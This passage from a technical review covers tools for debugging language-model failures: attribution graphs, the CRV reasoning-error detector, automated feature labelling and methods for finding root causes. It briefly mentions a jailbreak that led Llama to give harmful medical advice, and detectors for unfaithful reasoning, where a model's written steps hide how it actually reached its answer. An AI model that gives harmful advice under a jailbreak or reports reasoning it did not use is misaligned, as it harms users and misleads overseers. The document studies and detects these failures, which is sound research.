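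They ask researchers to repeat each analysis on control networks, such as the same architecture with random weights, with only some layers reset, or partway through training. They also ask researchers to report how much an explanation varies with the data and settings, and to report every explanation if several pass these tests. Twenty random controls can be enough, because if the real network scores higher than all 20, the p-value is 1/21, just under the conventional 0.05.

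Méloux and colleagues expect these checks to take little compute for most methods, but attribution graphs may be an exception. Transcoders trained on the real model would probably fit a random one badly, so each fair control would need its own transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training transcoders for Gemma 2 2B takes 210 H100-hours, so 20 controls would take about 4,200 H100-hours.

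Intervening on the original model partly answers the objection. Méloux and colleagues agree that more targeted interventions are the main remedy for redundancy. But causal methods, too, have produced explanations of random networks, and a good result for one explanation does not rule out a competing one.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that when they suppressed a feature with attention frozen, the features directly connected to it were almost certain to change, because the experiment used the same fixed weights as the graph. Only the indirect effects further along the path really test the explanation. They also typically tried the intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect.

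Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6. The model answered 91, so a developer who had run only the first experiment would have been left with an explanation that was at best incomplete.

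Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their demands because it aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use their graphs to generate hypotheses. A developer debugging a model could do the same by treating the graph as a list of possible causes and confirming the cause with a separate experiment before changing any weights.

### Automating the reading

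An experienced person needs about two hours to read the graph for one prompt, according to a figure quoted in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026). The paper, a revised version of the 2025 work on probe prompting, presents software that groups and names the features.

The software first has a language model write four or five variations of the original prompt, called probes. One feature in the Dallas graph was most active on the word "is", which suggested little about its role. On the probes it was most active on "is", "the" or "as", always just before the word "capital", so fixed rules classified it as a feature that promotes "capital". Other features represent a single word, a family of related words or a relationship. Features with the same role and name form a supernode, and a researcher can check which rule placed each feature.

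On Gemma 2 2B, the Dallas graph contained 1,182 features, and the software grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes. The grouped graph had a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for a version that people labelled by hand. Part of the software's advantage comes from keeping much more of the graph, since the hand-labelled version had only 21 features in five supernodes.

Birardi and Paulo tested the supernode names by suppressing the supernodes for one entity, amplifying those for another, and checking whether the model's answer changed accordingly. As a control, they did the same with equal numbers of random features from the same layers.

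| What the model had to recall | Pairs tested | Success with named supernodes | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the artist who made a painting | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

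The results with random features make it unlikely that just any large disturbance would have had the same effect. But the success rates are generous, because the researchers tried seven combinations of supernodes for each pair and, if the standard twentyfold amplification failed, searched for a strength that worked. They did the same for the random features, so the comparison between the two is fairer than the absolute rates.

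In a smaller test with Dallas as the target, the software's supernodes redirected the answer for 40 of 49 other states and the human-labeled ones did so for 38, although the human labels covered only the Dallas side of each swap. All four tasks involve two-step factual recall with a fixed sentence pattern. The weak result for paintings suggests that success on one such task does not guarantee success on another, let alone on longer reasoning.

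### Tracing neurons instead of features

A graph's nodes can also be the model's own neurons. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes and labels such graphs. The researchers, from Stanford University and the AI research organisation Transluce, worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Zhao and colleagues also studied. They run the model unchanged and simplify only the backward calculation of influence, treating each non-linear operation as multiplication by a constant.

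This method needs no transcoders, so it avoids the work of training them and their reconstruction errors. It is still an approximation, because the simplified backward calculation holds only for the given input and leaves out how the attention patterns arose. Arora and colleagues call the result a replacement model too.

*ADAG* describes a neuron by how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. The software groups neurons with similar profiles, and a language model writes labels for each group. Another language model then tries to predict the contributions from the label alone, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual contributions.

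For eight groups from the Dallas task, machine-written labels scored about the same on average as human ones for the inputs (0.774 against 0.779) and higher for the outputs (0.812 against 0.648). The comparison somewhat favours the software, because it writes several labels and keeps the one with the highest score. A person still has to choose the number of groups. Arora and colleagues also report finding groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that led Llama to give harmful medical advice, which is closer to debugging than the state-capital task is. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents another way to automate the labelling.

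Neuron graphs are useful only if they are small enough to read and their neurons have recognisable meanings. On size, Arora and colleagues cite *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) as showing that neuron circuits are about as sparse as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. The evidence that neurons have recognisable meanings is mixed. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features substantially better than neurons on all their measures, including interpretability, but still expected neuron graphs to yield useful insights.

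Nick Cammarata's essay of October 2026 would, if correct, make the case for neurons much stronger. Besides his sample from GPT-2 XL, he audited Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports his estimate that nearly 90 per cent of "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, have one main job. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons, according to Hindustan Times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a solid contribution but points out that the two percentages are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

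One of his examples is a neuron in an image model that is active for both animal faces and the fronts of cars. He reinterprets it as a detector of pointed shapes. A broad enough label can cover almost any collection of examples, but for debugging it also has to predict when the neuron will be active on new inputs. Labels for features can also be too broad. In their work on addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They could correct such mistakes because they could test every sum of two numbers below 100. But nobody can list all the inputs that might activate a feature for, say, harmful requests.

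### Computing and labour

With transcoders, much of the computation happens before anyone examines a failure. Zhao and colleagues trained transcoders with 131,072 features per layer on 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs. Each feature has at least an encoder vector and a decoder vector, each with 4,096 numbers, so the transcoders for all 32 layers contain at least 34 billion weights, over four times as many as the 8-billion-parameter model they help to explain.

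Building each graph takes one backward pass per active feature. At 88 active features per token, a 100-token prompt would need about 8,800 passes, unless the developer processes only the most influential features.

For a team with many failures to examine, reading the graphs could take longer than computing them. At two hours per graph, 100 failures would take 200 hours, or five working weeks for one person. If only a quarter of the graphs gave a satisfying answer, as in Anthropic's estimate, each useful graph would take an average of eight hours. Automatic labels could shorten the reading, but someone would still have to test each explanation by intervening on the model. Zhao and colleagues' error detector doesn't require anyone to read the graph, because it uses measurements of the graph rather than the meanings of its features.

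## Detecting faulty reasoning from the shape of the graph

Zhao and colleagues' detector, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), reduces the graph for each reasoning step to a list of numbers, such as the number of nodes and how densely they are connected. A classifier then uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong. The researchers expected faulty reasoning to leave recognisable patterns in the graph. If they are right, a developer could scan thousands of outputs and read only the graphs of the suspicious ones.

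### Collecting right and wrong steps

The CRV classifier needs labelled examples of reasoning, along with the activations of the model that wrote it. Public collections of labelled reasoning contain only text, so the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", and word problems from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics questions.

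For the two kinds of expression, the researchers checked each step in two ways. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged whether the step was right. They also asked the smaller model to write out what remained of the expression after the step, and a program computed whether its value had changed. For example, after the step "3 + 5 = 8" in (3 + 5) × 2, the remainder should be 8 × 2, which still equals 16. They kept only the steps on which both checks agreed. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model's labels and reviewed some of them by hand.

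Steps that follow a mistake are hard to label. In one solution, the model multiplied too early and got 98, then wrote "98 + 7 = 105". The addition is correct, but the solution was already wrong. When four of the researchers labelled about 700 steps from the expressions, they agreed with each other on 87.3 per cent and with the judge on 84.1 per cent. Most disagreements were about steps that followed a mistake, so the researchers discarded every step after the first mistake in each solution.

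The double check made the labels more reliable, but it seems to have removed most of the failures. Llama gave the wrong final answer to about 9,250 of the 40,000 arithmetic expressions the researchers generated. Each of those solutions must contain at least one wrong step, yet the arithmetic data contain only about 1,900 wrong steps. If all the solutions went through the double check, it removed roughly four in five failures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is more likely to remove ambiguous errors than correct steps. CRV's scores on the expressions therefore measure how well it detects errors clear enough for both checks to catch.

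### Turning a graph into a prediction

The researchers made one graph per step, at the step's last token. For the step "7 × 14 = 98", the graph therefore shows which features influenced what the model wrote after "98". The features that produced "98" appear only if they also influenced what came next.

After pruning each graph, they computed three families of measurements. The global family includes the number of active features, the number of nodes that remain after pruning, and the model's confidence in the next token. The node family describes how active the features are, how much influence they and the error nodes have, and which layers the features are in. The topological family describes how the nodes are connected: the density of the graph (the share of possible edges that are present), whether a few nodes act as hubs, whether the graph falls into separate pieces, and how short the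 path is from the prompt to the output.

The classifier is a gradient-boosting model, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It scores every step, and a higher score means the step is more likely to be wrong. For the expressions, the researchers trained it on 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest.

### How well CRV ranks the steps

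The main measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong steps the classifier flags against the share of correct steps it flags, as the score needed to flag a step falls. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100.

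Zhao and colleagues compared CRV with ten other methods. Five use only the model's logits. The other five use its activations, and they include probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations.

| Task | Wrong steps in the data | CRV | Best other method | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 | 54.22 |
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 | 52.91 |
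| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 | 55.86 |

CRV clearly outperformed the alternatives on all three tasks. The best alternative on Boolean logic was the probability of the most likely next token, and on the other two tasks it was the "energy" score, which combines all the logits into one number. The Boolean result is the least certain because the test data contained only about 50 incorrect steps.

The advantage also holds with a simple classifier. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the measurements, scored 89.5 on arithmetic, 76.4 on Boolean logic and 73.8 on GSM8K, beating gradient boosting on two of the three tasks.

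The researchers also made the graph at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step in question. The AUROC fell to 85.95 on arithmetic and 68.66 on Boolean logic, but stayed about the same on GSM8K, at 70.32. Much of the signal is therefore present before the model writes the mistake. The computation may have already gone wrong by then, or the graph may reflect how hard the step is. The difference matters for debugging because a model can still get a hard step right.

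### How many flags are correct

According to VentureBeat's *Meta researchers open the LLM black box to repair flawed AI reasoning*, CRV can detect reasoning errors "with high accuracy". Accuracy is a poor measure when errors are rare, since a program that labelled every arithmetic step correct would be 98.8 per cent accurate. A developer needs to know the precision, which is the proportion of flagged steps that are wrong.

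To catch 95 per cent of the wrong arithmetic steps, CRV also has to flag 37.09 per cent of the correct ones. Suppose it examines 100,000 steps, of which 1,200 are wrong. It catches 1,140 of these, but it also flags about 36,600 of the 98,800 correct steps. The precision is

1,140 / (1,140 + 36,600) ≈ 3%

so the developer would have to examine about 33 flagged steps to find one error. That is better than checking steps at random, which would take about 83. On GSM8K the same calculation gives a precision of 7.8 per cent, barely above the 6.6 per cent of all steps that are wrong.

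The arithmetic figure may be too pessimistic, because the labelling filter removed so many failures. If each missing failure contributed one wrong step, the true error rate would be nearer 6 per cent and the precision about 14 per cent. This assumes CRV would rank the discarded errors as well as it ranked the clear ones, which nobody has tested.

Precision also improves if the developer accepts missing more errors. Averaged over all levels of recall (the share of wrong steps caught), CRV's precision on arithmetic was about 29 per cent, and a random forest classifier reached 44 per cent with the same measurements. A developer who wants a few failures to study can therefore take only the highest-scoring steps, but CRV would be a poor monitor if it had to catch nearly every mistake.

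### Transfer between tasks

CRV would be more useful on tasks whose answers are hard to check than on arithmetic, which a calculator can check. But labels are scarce for those tasks, so ideally a developer could train CRV on arithmetic and then use it elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this works by training it on one task and measuring its AUROC on another.

| Training data | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on Boolean logic | Tested on GSM8K |
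|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 61.58 | 57.04 |
| Boolean logic | 69.59 | 75.87 | 44.37 |
| GSM8K | 55.11 | 45.77 | 70.17 |
| All three | 90.51 | 65.18 | 70.62 |
| Best other method | 76.45 | 58.81 | 62.55 |

The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. The arithmetic classifier did slightly better than the best alternative on Boolean logic, but every other transferred classifier did worse. Two scores were below 50, meaning the classifier tended to rank correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. The researchers conclude that errors in different tasks produce different patterns.

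Training one classifier on all three tasks restored most of the performance, although its Boolean score was still more than ten points below the specialised classifier's. One classifier can therefore cover several tasks, but this one was trained on labelled examples from every task it was tested on, so the result is not evidence that it would work well on a new task. A developer would still need labelled mistakes from their own task.

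### How much of the signal is structure

The researchers call the measurements a "structural fingerprint" of the computation. They removed each family of measurements in turn and retrained the arithmetic classifier. The AUROC fell from 92.47 to 90.89 without the topological measurements, to 89.62 without the global ones, and to 88.31 without the node ones. At least on arithmetic, CRV seems to depend more on how active and influential the features are than on how they are connected. But the families overlap, so the others may partly make up for the missing one, and the topological measurements might do better by themselves than this test suggests.

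Zhao and colleagues also compare five of the measurements on right and wrong steps in GSM8K. The total number of active features differed most, with averages 0.855 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the feature count alone would give an AUROC of about 73, slightly better than the full classifier's 70.17.

The total number of active features may mostly measure the length of the text. CRV's transcoders allow at most 128 active features per layer for each token, so with 32 layers a token can contribute at most 4,096. The totals on GSM8K run from roughly 0.5 to 2 million, which at that maximum would correspond to texts of about 120 to 490 tokens. Longer problems are probably harder, and steps late in a solution may be more error-prone. The labels could strengthen the connection between length and errors, because the researchers instructed the judge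 to mark introductory phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" as correct, and these usually come early.

The ten methods compared with CRV don't include a classifier given only the length of the text, which would show how much of CRV's performance length explains. Length probably doesn't explain all of it, because CRV still outperformed the other methods when the researchers separately tested arithmetic expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators. The texts in each of these tests should vary less in length, although some variation remains because steps come at different points in a solution.

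Zhao and colleagues also plotted the measurements in two dimensions. The wrong steps lay inside the area covered by the correct ones, and part of that area, which they call a "zone of computational integrity", contained only correct steps. On GSM8K, however, correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 14 to 1, and a larger group will usually spread further on a plot even if both groups come from the same distribution.

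### Were the probes a fair comparison?

CRV takes far more computation than a probe, so developers deciding whether to use graphs need to know how the two compare. The probes barely beat guessing, with AUROCs between 53 and 56. Either the activations contain little usable information about errors until someone turns them into a graph, or the probes were weak.

The choice of layer suggests that the probes were weak. The researchers trained a probe on each layer and selected the best using a small validation set. For Boolean logic and GSM8K this was layer 0, where the model has converted the tokens to vectors but has not yet run any attention or MLPs. A probe there can detect which words a step contains but not how the model processed them. It would be surprising if 31 further layers added nothing useful, especially as Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that used probes to predict whether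 a model's reasoning was correct.

A probe also has to fit 4,096 weights, one for each number in the vector, and the Boolean training set contained only about 200 wrong steps. CRV uses far fewer measurements, so it can learn more easily from so few examples. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in a step, which could weaken a signal concentrated in one token, although they report that a probe on the last token did slightly worse.

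CRV also has information that these probes lack, including the model's confidence in the next token and, indirectly, the length of the text. A stronger comparison would give a probe those numbers and let it use several layers. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) follows a related design, adding measurements of a graph's curvature, an aspect of its shape, to the input of existing verifiers. Comparing the results with those of the unmodified verifiers can isolate what the graph contributes. Its graph is built from attention, while CRV's graphs hold attention patterns fixed.

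### Evidence from other teams

The machine-learning conference ICLR selected the CRV paper for an oral presentation in 2026, but few independent tests of the method exist. Shen and colleagues used CRV to detect unfaithful reasoning, in which the written steps do not reflect how the model reached its answer. They ran it on the same Llama model with the transcoders that Zhao's team released. Since unfaithful reasoning can still be correct, this tested CRV on a new task rather than replicating the original result. CRV was 68 per cent accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and 63 per cent on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. On two other datasets, it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

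Graph measurements can also predict how well a probe will detect a concept in a model's activations. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced graphs from a probe's score instead of from the next token, to show why a concept such as toxicity is detectable. They then used 35 graph measurements to predict the probe's accuracy at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91, though the effect was weaker in Llama 3.2 1B. At the layers where the probes worked best, influence was concentrated in a few strong nodes.

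### Wrong answers from retrieved documents

The most relevant outside evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can still answer incorrectly when the right passage is in the prompt. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared graphs of right and wrong answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct on three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the answers, and they collected 500 right and 500 wrong ones for each set.

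They merged all the features at each token, so their graphs show influence between tokens rather than between features. They then measured each graph's longest path, its density, and the average number of connections per node. They also measured how often three nodes had no edges between them, how often two nodes fed into a third, and how strongly influence was concentrated in a single hub.

On all three question sets, the graphs of wrong answers had shorter paths and fewer connections, and more of the influence ran through a single hub. Correct answers also drew more on the middle layers (about 8 to 18), while wrong ones relied more on early layers. The researchers found the same structural differences in Qwen3 8B. They interpret the differences as a sign that the model matched superficial details in the documents instead of working through the question.

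That is plausible, but the right and wrong answers may also have differed in length or difficulty, because the researchers only balanced how many there were of each. Longer texts produce graphs with more nodes, which can change both the density and the length of the longest path. Concentrated influence also doesn't always indicate a problem. Palit and colleagues found it in the layers where a concept was easiest to detect, whereas here it accompanied wrong answers.

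Guo and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict from the graph whether an answer was correct. For each question set, they used 500 graphs for training and validation and another 500 for testing. Their baseline was to ask the model whether its own answer was right and check whether "Yes" or "No" had the higher probability. They report that the graph detector improved accuracy over this baseline by 11.53 per cent on average. The baseline is fairly weak, because language models can be bad at assessing their own answers. Guo and colleagues did not compare the detector with a probe. Half of the test answers were wrong, so the detector's precision would fall in a system that made fewer mistakes.

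The researchers also used the graphs to design an intervention. They gave the model 667 questions with a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages. In the graphs of wrong answers, the question tokens had less influence on one another, and more of their influence went directly to parts of the answer that matched the passages. In the early layers, the researchers therefore multiplied the attention between question tokens by 1.5 and halved the attention to the retrieved passages. In later layers, they multiplied the attention linking the question to the generated text by 1.5.

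Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent, a net gain of about 34 questions. One question asked which character a singer plays in the film *Country Strong*. The unmodified model gave the singer's name, Tim McGraw, while the modified one went on to name the character, James Canter.

This goes further than detection because it changes the model's behaviour across a set of questions without anyone first identifying the wrong answers. However, it does not change the weights, so the changes to attention have to be applied every time the model runs. The evidence for the diagnosis is also limited, because the researchers studied the failures and measured the improvement on the same 667 questions, and compared the result only with the unmodified model. Emphasising the question might help even if their account of the failures is wrong.

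### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

CIE-Scorer, a detector for unfaithful reasoning built by Shen and colleagues, compares a model's written steps with its computation. It makes a small attribution graph for each sentence and uses these graphs to map how the sentences relate to one another. It then builds a second map from the model's activations as the model processes the sentences, and treats a large difference between the two maps as a sign of unfaithfulness.

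CIE-Scorer was 69 to 78 per cent accurate on four datasets, compared with 53 to 74 per cent for a language model that judged the text. It used about half as much memory as CRV because it traces only selected tokens. But the labels came from people who read the text for signs of unfaithfulness, such as steps that seemed to justify an answer already chosen. They could not observe the model's computation, so the scores measure agreement with human judgement rather than with the model's real reasoning.

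### What the developer still has to find out

CRV flagged the step "7 × 14 = 98" in the model's solution to 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The multiplication is correct, but the model should have added the last 7 first, which a developer can see only by looking at the whole expression. CRV's score is a single number, so it does not distinguish an order-of-operations mistake from a miscalculation or a misread question. One attempt to sort failures into types by graph structure did not succeed, as the discussion of realistic tasks describes.

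A flag also doesn't identify which part of the model is responsible. For this mistake, Zhao and colleagues checked which measurements had contributed most to the prediction and found unusually high activation in a late layer. They traced it to a feature associated with multiplication, and suppressing that feature corrected the answer. This worked because one feature stood out and had a recognisable meaning. If a flag comes from small changes in many measurements, there may be no single feature to trace it to. If it mainly reflects a long or difficult problem, the step may contain no fault.

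## What makes something the root cause of a failure, and how to test it

To call a feature the root cause of a failure, a developer has to show that it produced the wrong answer she is investigating and that it also produces similar wrong answers. She should first check whether the fault lies outside the model, because if it does, she doesn't need to test either claim.

### Whether the model is at fault

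A deployed model can receive wrong written instructions or wrong information from software tools, and the person or model judging its answers can also be wrong. *CARE* describes a customer-service agent at a food-delivery company. An outside language model assigns each of the agent's confirmed failures to one of five causes.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The wrong decision recurs with the same instructions and working tools | Train the model |
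| Instructions | The policy or prompt is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Rewrite it |
| Tools and surrounding software | Data arrive in the wrong form, or a request goes to the wrong place | Repair the software |
| Judge | The verdict lacks support, or reviewers disagree | Discard the verdict |
| Infrastructure | A request timed out or a file is missing | Restore the service |

Only failures in the first row become training data. If the company trained on the others too, the model could learn to work around a broken tool, and the workaround might cause new failures once somebody fixed the tool.

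In one conversation, a customer had paid Merchant A for an order that was still unconfirmed. The order lookup tool returned an older order from Merchant B, and the agent reported on that order even though the customer had just named Merchant A. When the customer objected, the agent acknowledged the correction, but the card it showed for confirmation was still for the Merchant B order. The conversation ended with a transfer to a human, and the agent never checked the right order.

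The tool contributed to this failure, since it kept returning the old order. The model probably did too, since it could have detected that the merchants did not match. Replaying the conversation with one change at a time would help to separate their contributions, but it might not identify a single cause. For example, the failure might disappear if the tool returned the right order, but also if a different model used the same faulty tool and asked the customer which order they meant.

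*CARE* treats the earliest defect as the root cause. If a tool failed first, engineers repair the tool, even if the model made mistakes later, because the model based those later decisions on wrong information. This is a sensible way to choose what to fix first, but it doesn't show whether the model would handle the next faulty lookup any better. *CARE* does not report which cause the company settled on for this conversation, or how often its attributions are correct.

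Another conversation only looked like a failure. The customer was frustrated, the agent never gave a refund status, and it showed an order from the wrong merchant. On a second review, the inspectors concluded that the agent had taken the only step its instructions allowed, because the customer had not yet selected an order. Searching for the responsible feature would have been a mistake, since there was no fault to explain.

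### Levels at which a cause can be named

Once the developer has ruled out the surroundings as the cause, she can still describe the cause at several levels. The table lists possible causes at each level for Llama's mistake in 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), where it followed "5 + 9 = 14" with "7 × 14 = 98" instead of first adding the 7 inside the brackets. Most of these causes remain untested.

| Level | Possible cause | Change that would test it |
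|---|---|---|
| Input | The expression has brackets inside brackets | Write it as 7 × (5 + 9 + 7) |
| Reasoning step | The model multiplied before finishing the brackets | Replace the step with 14 + 7 = 21 |
| Internal feature | A multiplication feature was active too early | Set the feature to zero |
| Weights | Some connections activate that feature too readily | Change those weights |
| Training data | The model saw too few solutions with nested brackets | Add some and train again |

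All five descriptions could be true together. A lack of examples could have left the model with poorly adjusted weights, which activate the feature too early when the input has nested brackets, and the feature then leads to the wrong step. The descriptions differ in how much a correction at each level would achieve. Rewriting the expression helps with one question, but changing the weights affects how the model handles every later question, for better or worse.

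The input, the step and the feature are the easiest levels to test, because changing them takes only another run of the model, so it makes sense to start there. But a change to one run can show only that a factor mattered in that run. The developer also needs evidence from other failures before calling it the root cause.

### The earliest step whose correction rescues the answer

At the level of reasoning steps, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, give a precise definition. Let a failed solution T consist of steps s₁ to sₙ and a final answer. Let R(T, j, s′) be the new solution that results from keeping every step before step j, putting s′ in place of step j, and having the model write everything after it again. The root cause is step k, where

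k = min { j : R(T, j, s′) gives the right answer for some s′ }

The root cause of a failure is the earliest step that someone could replace to correct the answer. For the multiplication mistake, this seems to be step 2. If "14 + 7 = 21" replaces "7 × 14 = 98" there, the model only has to multiply 7 by 21.

Zhu and colleagues require a replacement to have the same granularity as the original step, such as one arithmetic operation for another. A replacement for step 1 can then give the result of 5 + 9 but not the rest of the solution. Without this limit, somebody could replace step 1 with "5 + 9 = 14, 14 + 7 = 21, 7 × 21 = 147", and the model would only have to copy the answer. This would work for any problem, so step 1 would be the root cause of every failure.

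The condition limits how much work a replacement does, but a short replacement can still contain a hint. "Finish the brackets before multiplying: 5 + 9 = 14" performs one operation and might well prevent the later mistake. Step 1 would then count as the root cause even though it was correct. *CARE* also forbids repairs from including information that the model did not have when it made the decision. For example, if the agent claimed that food was being prepared when the order's status was "not picked up", the repair may delete the claim but may not insert a status that became known only later. This rule excludes less in arithmetic, because the question already contains everything needed to solve it.

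Chance can also make step 1 count as the root cause under this definition. The model rewrites the later steps with some randomness, so it may avoid the mistake on the second attempt whatever the replacement was. Suppose it solves a problem half the time. If someone replaces step 1 with an equally good step and lets the model continue five times, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Zhu and colleagues use only problems for which the model produced both a right and a wrong solution within eight attempts, so this kind of luck is always possible.

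Comparing success rates would largely solve this problem:

effect(j) = P(right answer | step j replaced) − P(right answer | step j kept)

The model rewrites all the later steps in both cases. If it succeeds half the time after both the original "5 + 9 = 14" and an equivalent replacement, step 1 has an effect of zero. If it almost never succeeds after "7 × 14 = 98" but succeeds 90% of the time after "14 + 7 = 21", step 2 has an effect of about 0.9.

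*HPFA* avoids testing every step by comparing the failed solution with a successful one for the same problem. A language model breaks both into single steps, matches the steps they share, and draws a graph of which steps depend on which. This graph describes the written text, so it is not an attribution graph. The search starts at the successful answer and follows the dependencies back to a step that both solutions contain. It then tries to repair the unmatched steps that come after that point in the failed solution. If no repair works, it moves further back.

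The search works backwards and stops as soon as correcting a step fixes the answer. The definition requires the earliest such step, so the search may pick one that is too late. Working backwards also makes it less likely to pick step 1 as the root cause by accident.

The table shows the percentage of failures in which repairing the chosen step produced a correct answer within five rounds. AgentDebug is an earlier method that works from a list of error types, and AgenTracer uses a model trained to locate errors.

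| Task | Average steps | AgentDebug | AgenTracer | Paired solutions, no graph | Paired solutions and graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.2 | 37.6 | 46.2 | 81.4 | 76.9 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 12.4 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 54.9 | 64.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 14.0 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 11.9 | 23.0 |
| KodCode (programming) | 18.2 | 16.8 | 11.5 | 34.8 | 53.4 |
| CoQA (questions with private details removed) | – | 20.4 | 22.2 | 42.6 | 53.7 |

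Most of the improvement over the earlier methods on mathematics comes from having a successful solution to compare with. Adding the graph raises scores by 10 to 19 points on four of the tasks but lowers them by 4.5 points on GSM8K, where the solutions are shortest. Zhu and colleagues suggest that short solutions have few candidate steps, so the graph has little to narrow down. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in many ways besides length.

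Some of these successes are probably luck, but we can't tell how many because the table doesn't include results for letting the model continue from the same point without a repair. The effect of the graph is easier to trust because the versions with and without it used the same pairs of solutions and the same check.

The paired solution is the most useful part of this work for debugging a model. It can show the step at which a failed run departed from a successful one, and therefore which token to trace with an attribution graph, but it does not explain why the model took that step.

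### Two arithmetic mistakes corrected from inside

In the multiplication example, Zhao and colleagues traced the mistake to a single highly active multiplication feature in the last layer (feature 91,814). They reran the model up to the point of failure and set this feature to zero. The model then wrote "14 + 7 = 21" and "7 × 21 = 147", which is the right answer. The original run had ended with 105.

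The second example needed the opposite change. Given −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model correctly calculated 41 inside the brackets, but then treated the leading minus sign as −1 and subtracted 41 from it, writing "−1 − 41 = −42". The detector's measurements suggested that a multiplication signal was missing. The researchers found a multiplication feature in the graph and amplified it just before the mistaken step. The model then multiplied −1 by 41 and gave the right answer, −41.

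These experiments go further than the detection scores, which are evidence only that certain graphs and errors tend to occur together. In each experiment, changing a feature changed the answer in the direction the researchers had predicted from the graph. Zhao and colleagues present the work as exploratory and say it is "not a general-purpose solution".

They also describe the two corrections as evidence that the structural signatures of error are causally involved. That claim is stronger than the experiments support, because the signatures are measurements of the whole graph and the researchers did not change any of them independently. They changed one feature at a time, so the evidence concerns those two features.

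Even for the features, two successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed. Zhao and colleagues report no success rate, although their data contain plenty of wrong arithmetic steps on which they could have measured one. They also report no comparison with randomly chosen features. That comparison matters more here than in Birardi and Paulo's state-capital experiments, where random features hardly ever produced the intended answer. There, the intended answer was wrong for the prompt, so the model had no tendency to give it. But Llama already solves about 95 per cent of expressions with three operators, the length of both examples, so any change that disrupts the wrong step might lead it to produce the right one.

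The researchers also did not report what else the changes affected. The two examples suggest that fixes can conflict, because one required less multiplication and the other more. Permanently weakening multiplication features to prevent the first mistake could make the second more common.

Zhao and colleagues performed their analysis on the replacement model, so a developer who wanted to repair the original model would have to repeat the experiment on that model.

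### Why a successful suppression may treat a symptom

Feature 91,814 is in the last layer, which is a reason to doubt that it was the root cause. It has no later layers to influence, so it can only raise or lower the logits for the token the model is choosing. The original and corrected solutions diverge at the first word of step 2, where "Multiply" became "Add". If the suppression applied at that word, it had much the same effect as lowering the logit of "Multiply" directly.

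Earlier layers had presumably already selected multiplication, and the last-layer feature passed the result on. Suppressing that feature would then be like overwriting the stray 0 in Zeller's sorting program. To check this, the developer could trace the feature's incoming edges in the graph and intervene on the features they come from. If changing one of those also stops the last-layer feature from activating, the changed feature is closer to the source of the failure.

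The amplification result is open to a similar doubt. It shows that more multiplication is sufficient to get the right answer, but not that a lack of multiplication caused the wrong one. Multiplying by −1 is one way to make 41 negative, but the model could also have just put a minus sign in front of it.

Tracing backwards has no obvious stopping point, because every activation depends on earlier ones, all the way back to the input, and there was nothing wrong with the input. A sensible place to stop is the earliest feature whose activation differs between the failed run and a similar successful one, and which also explains other failures of the same kind. In the multiplication example, the successful run might be the same expression with one number changed.

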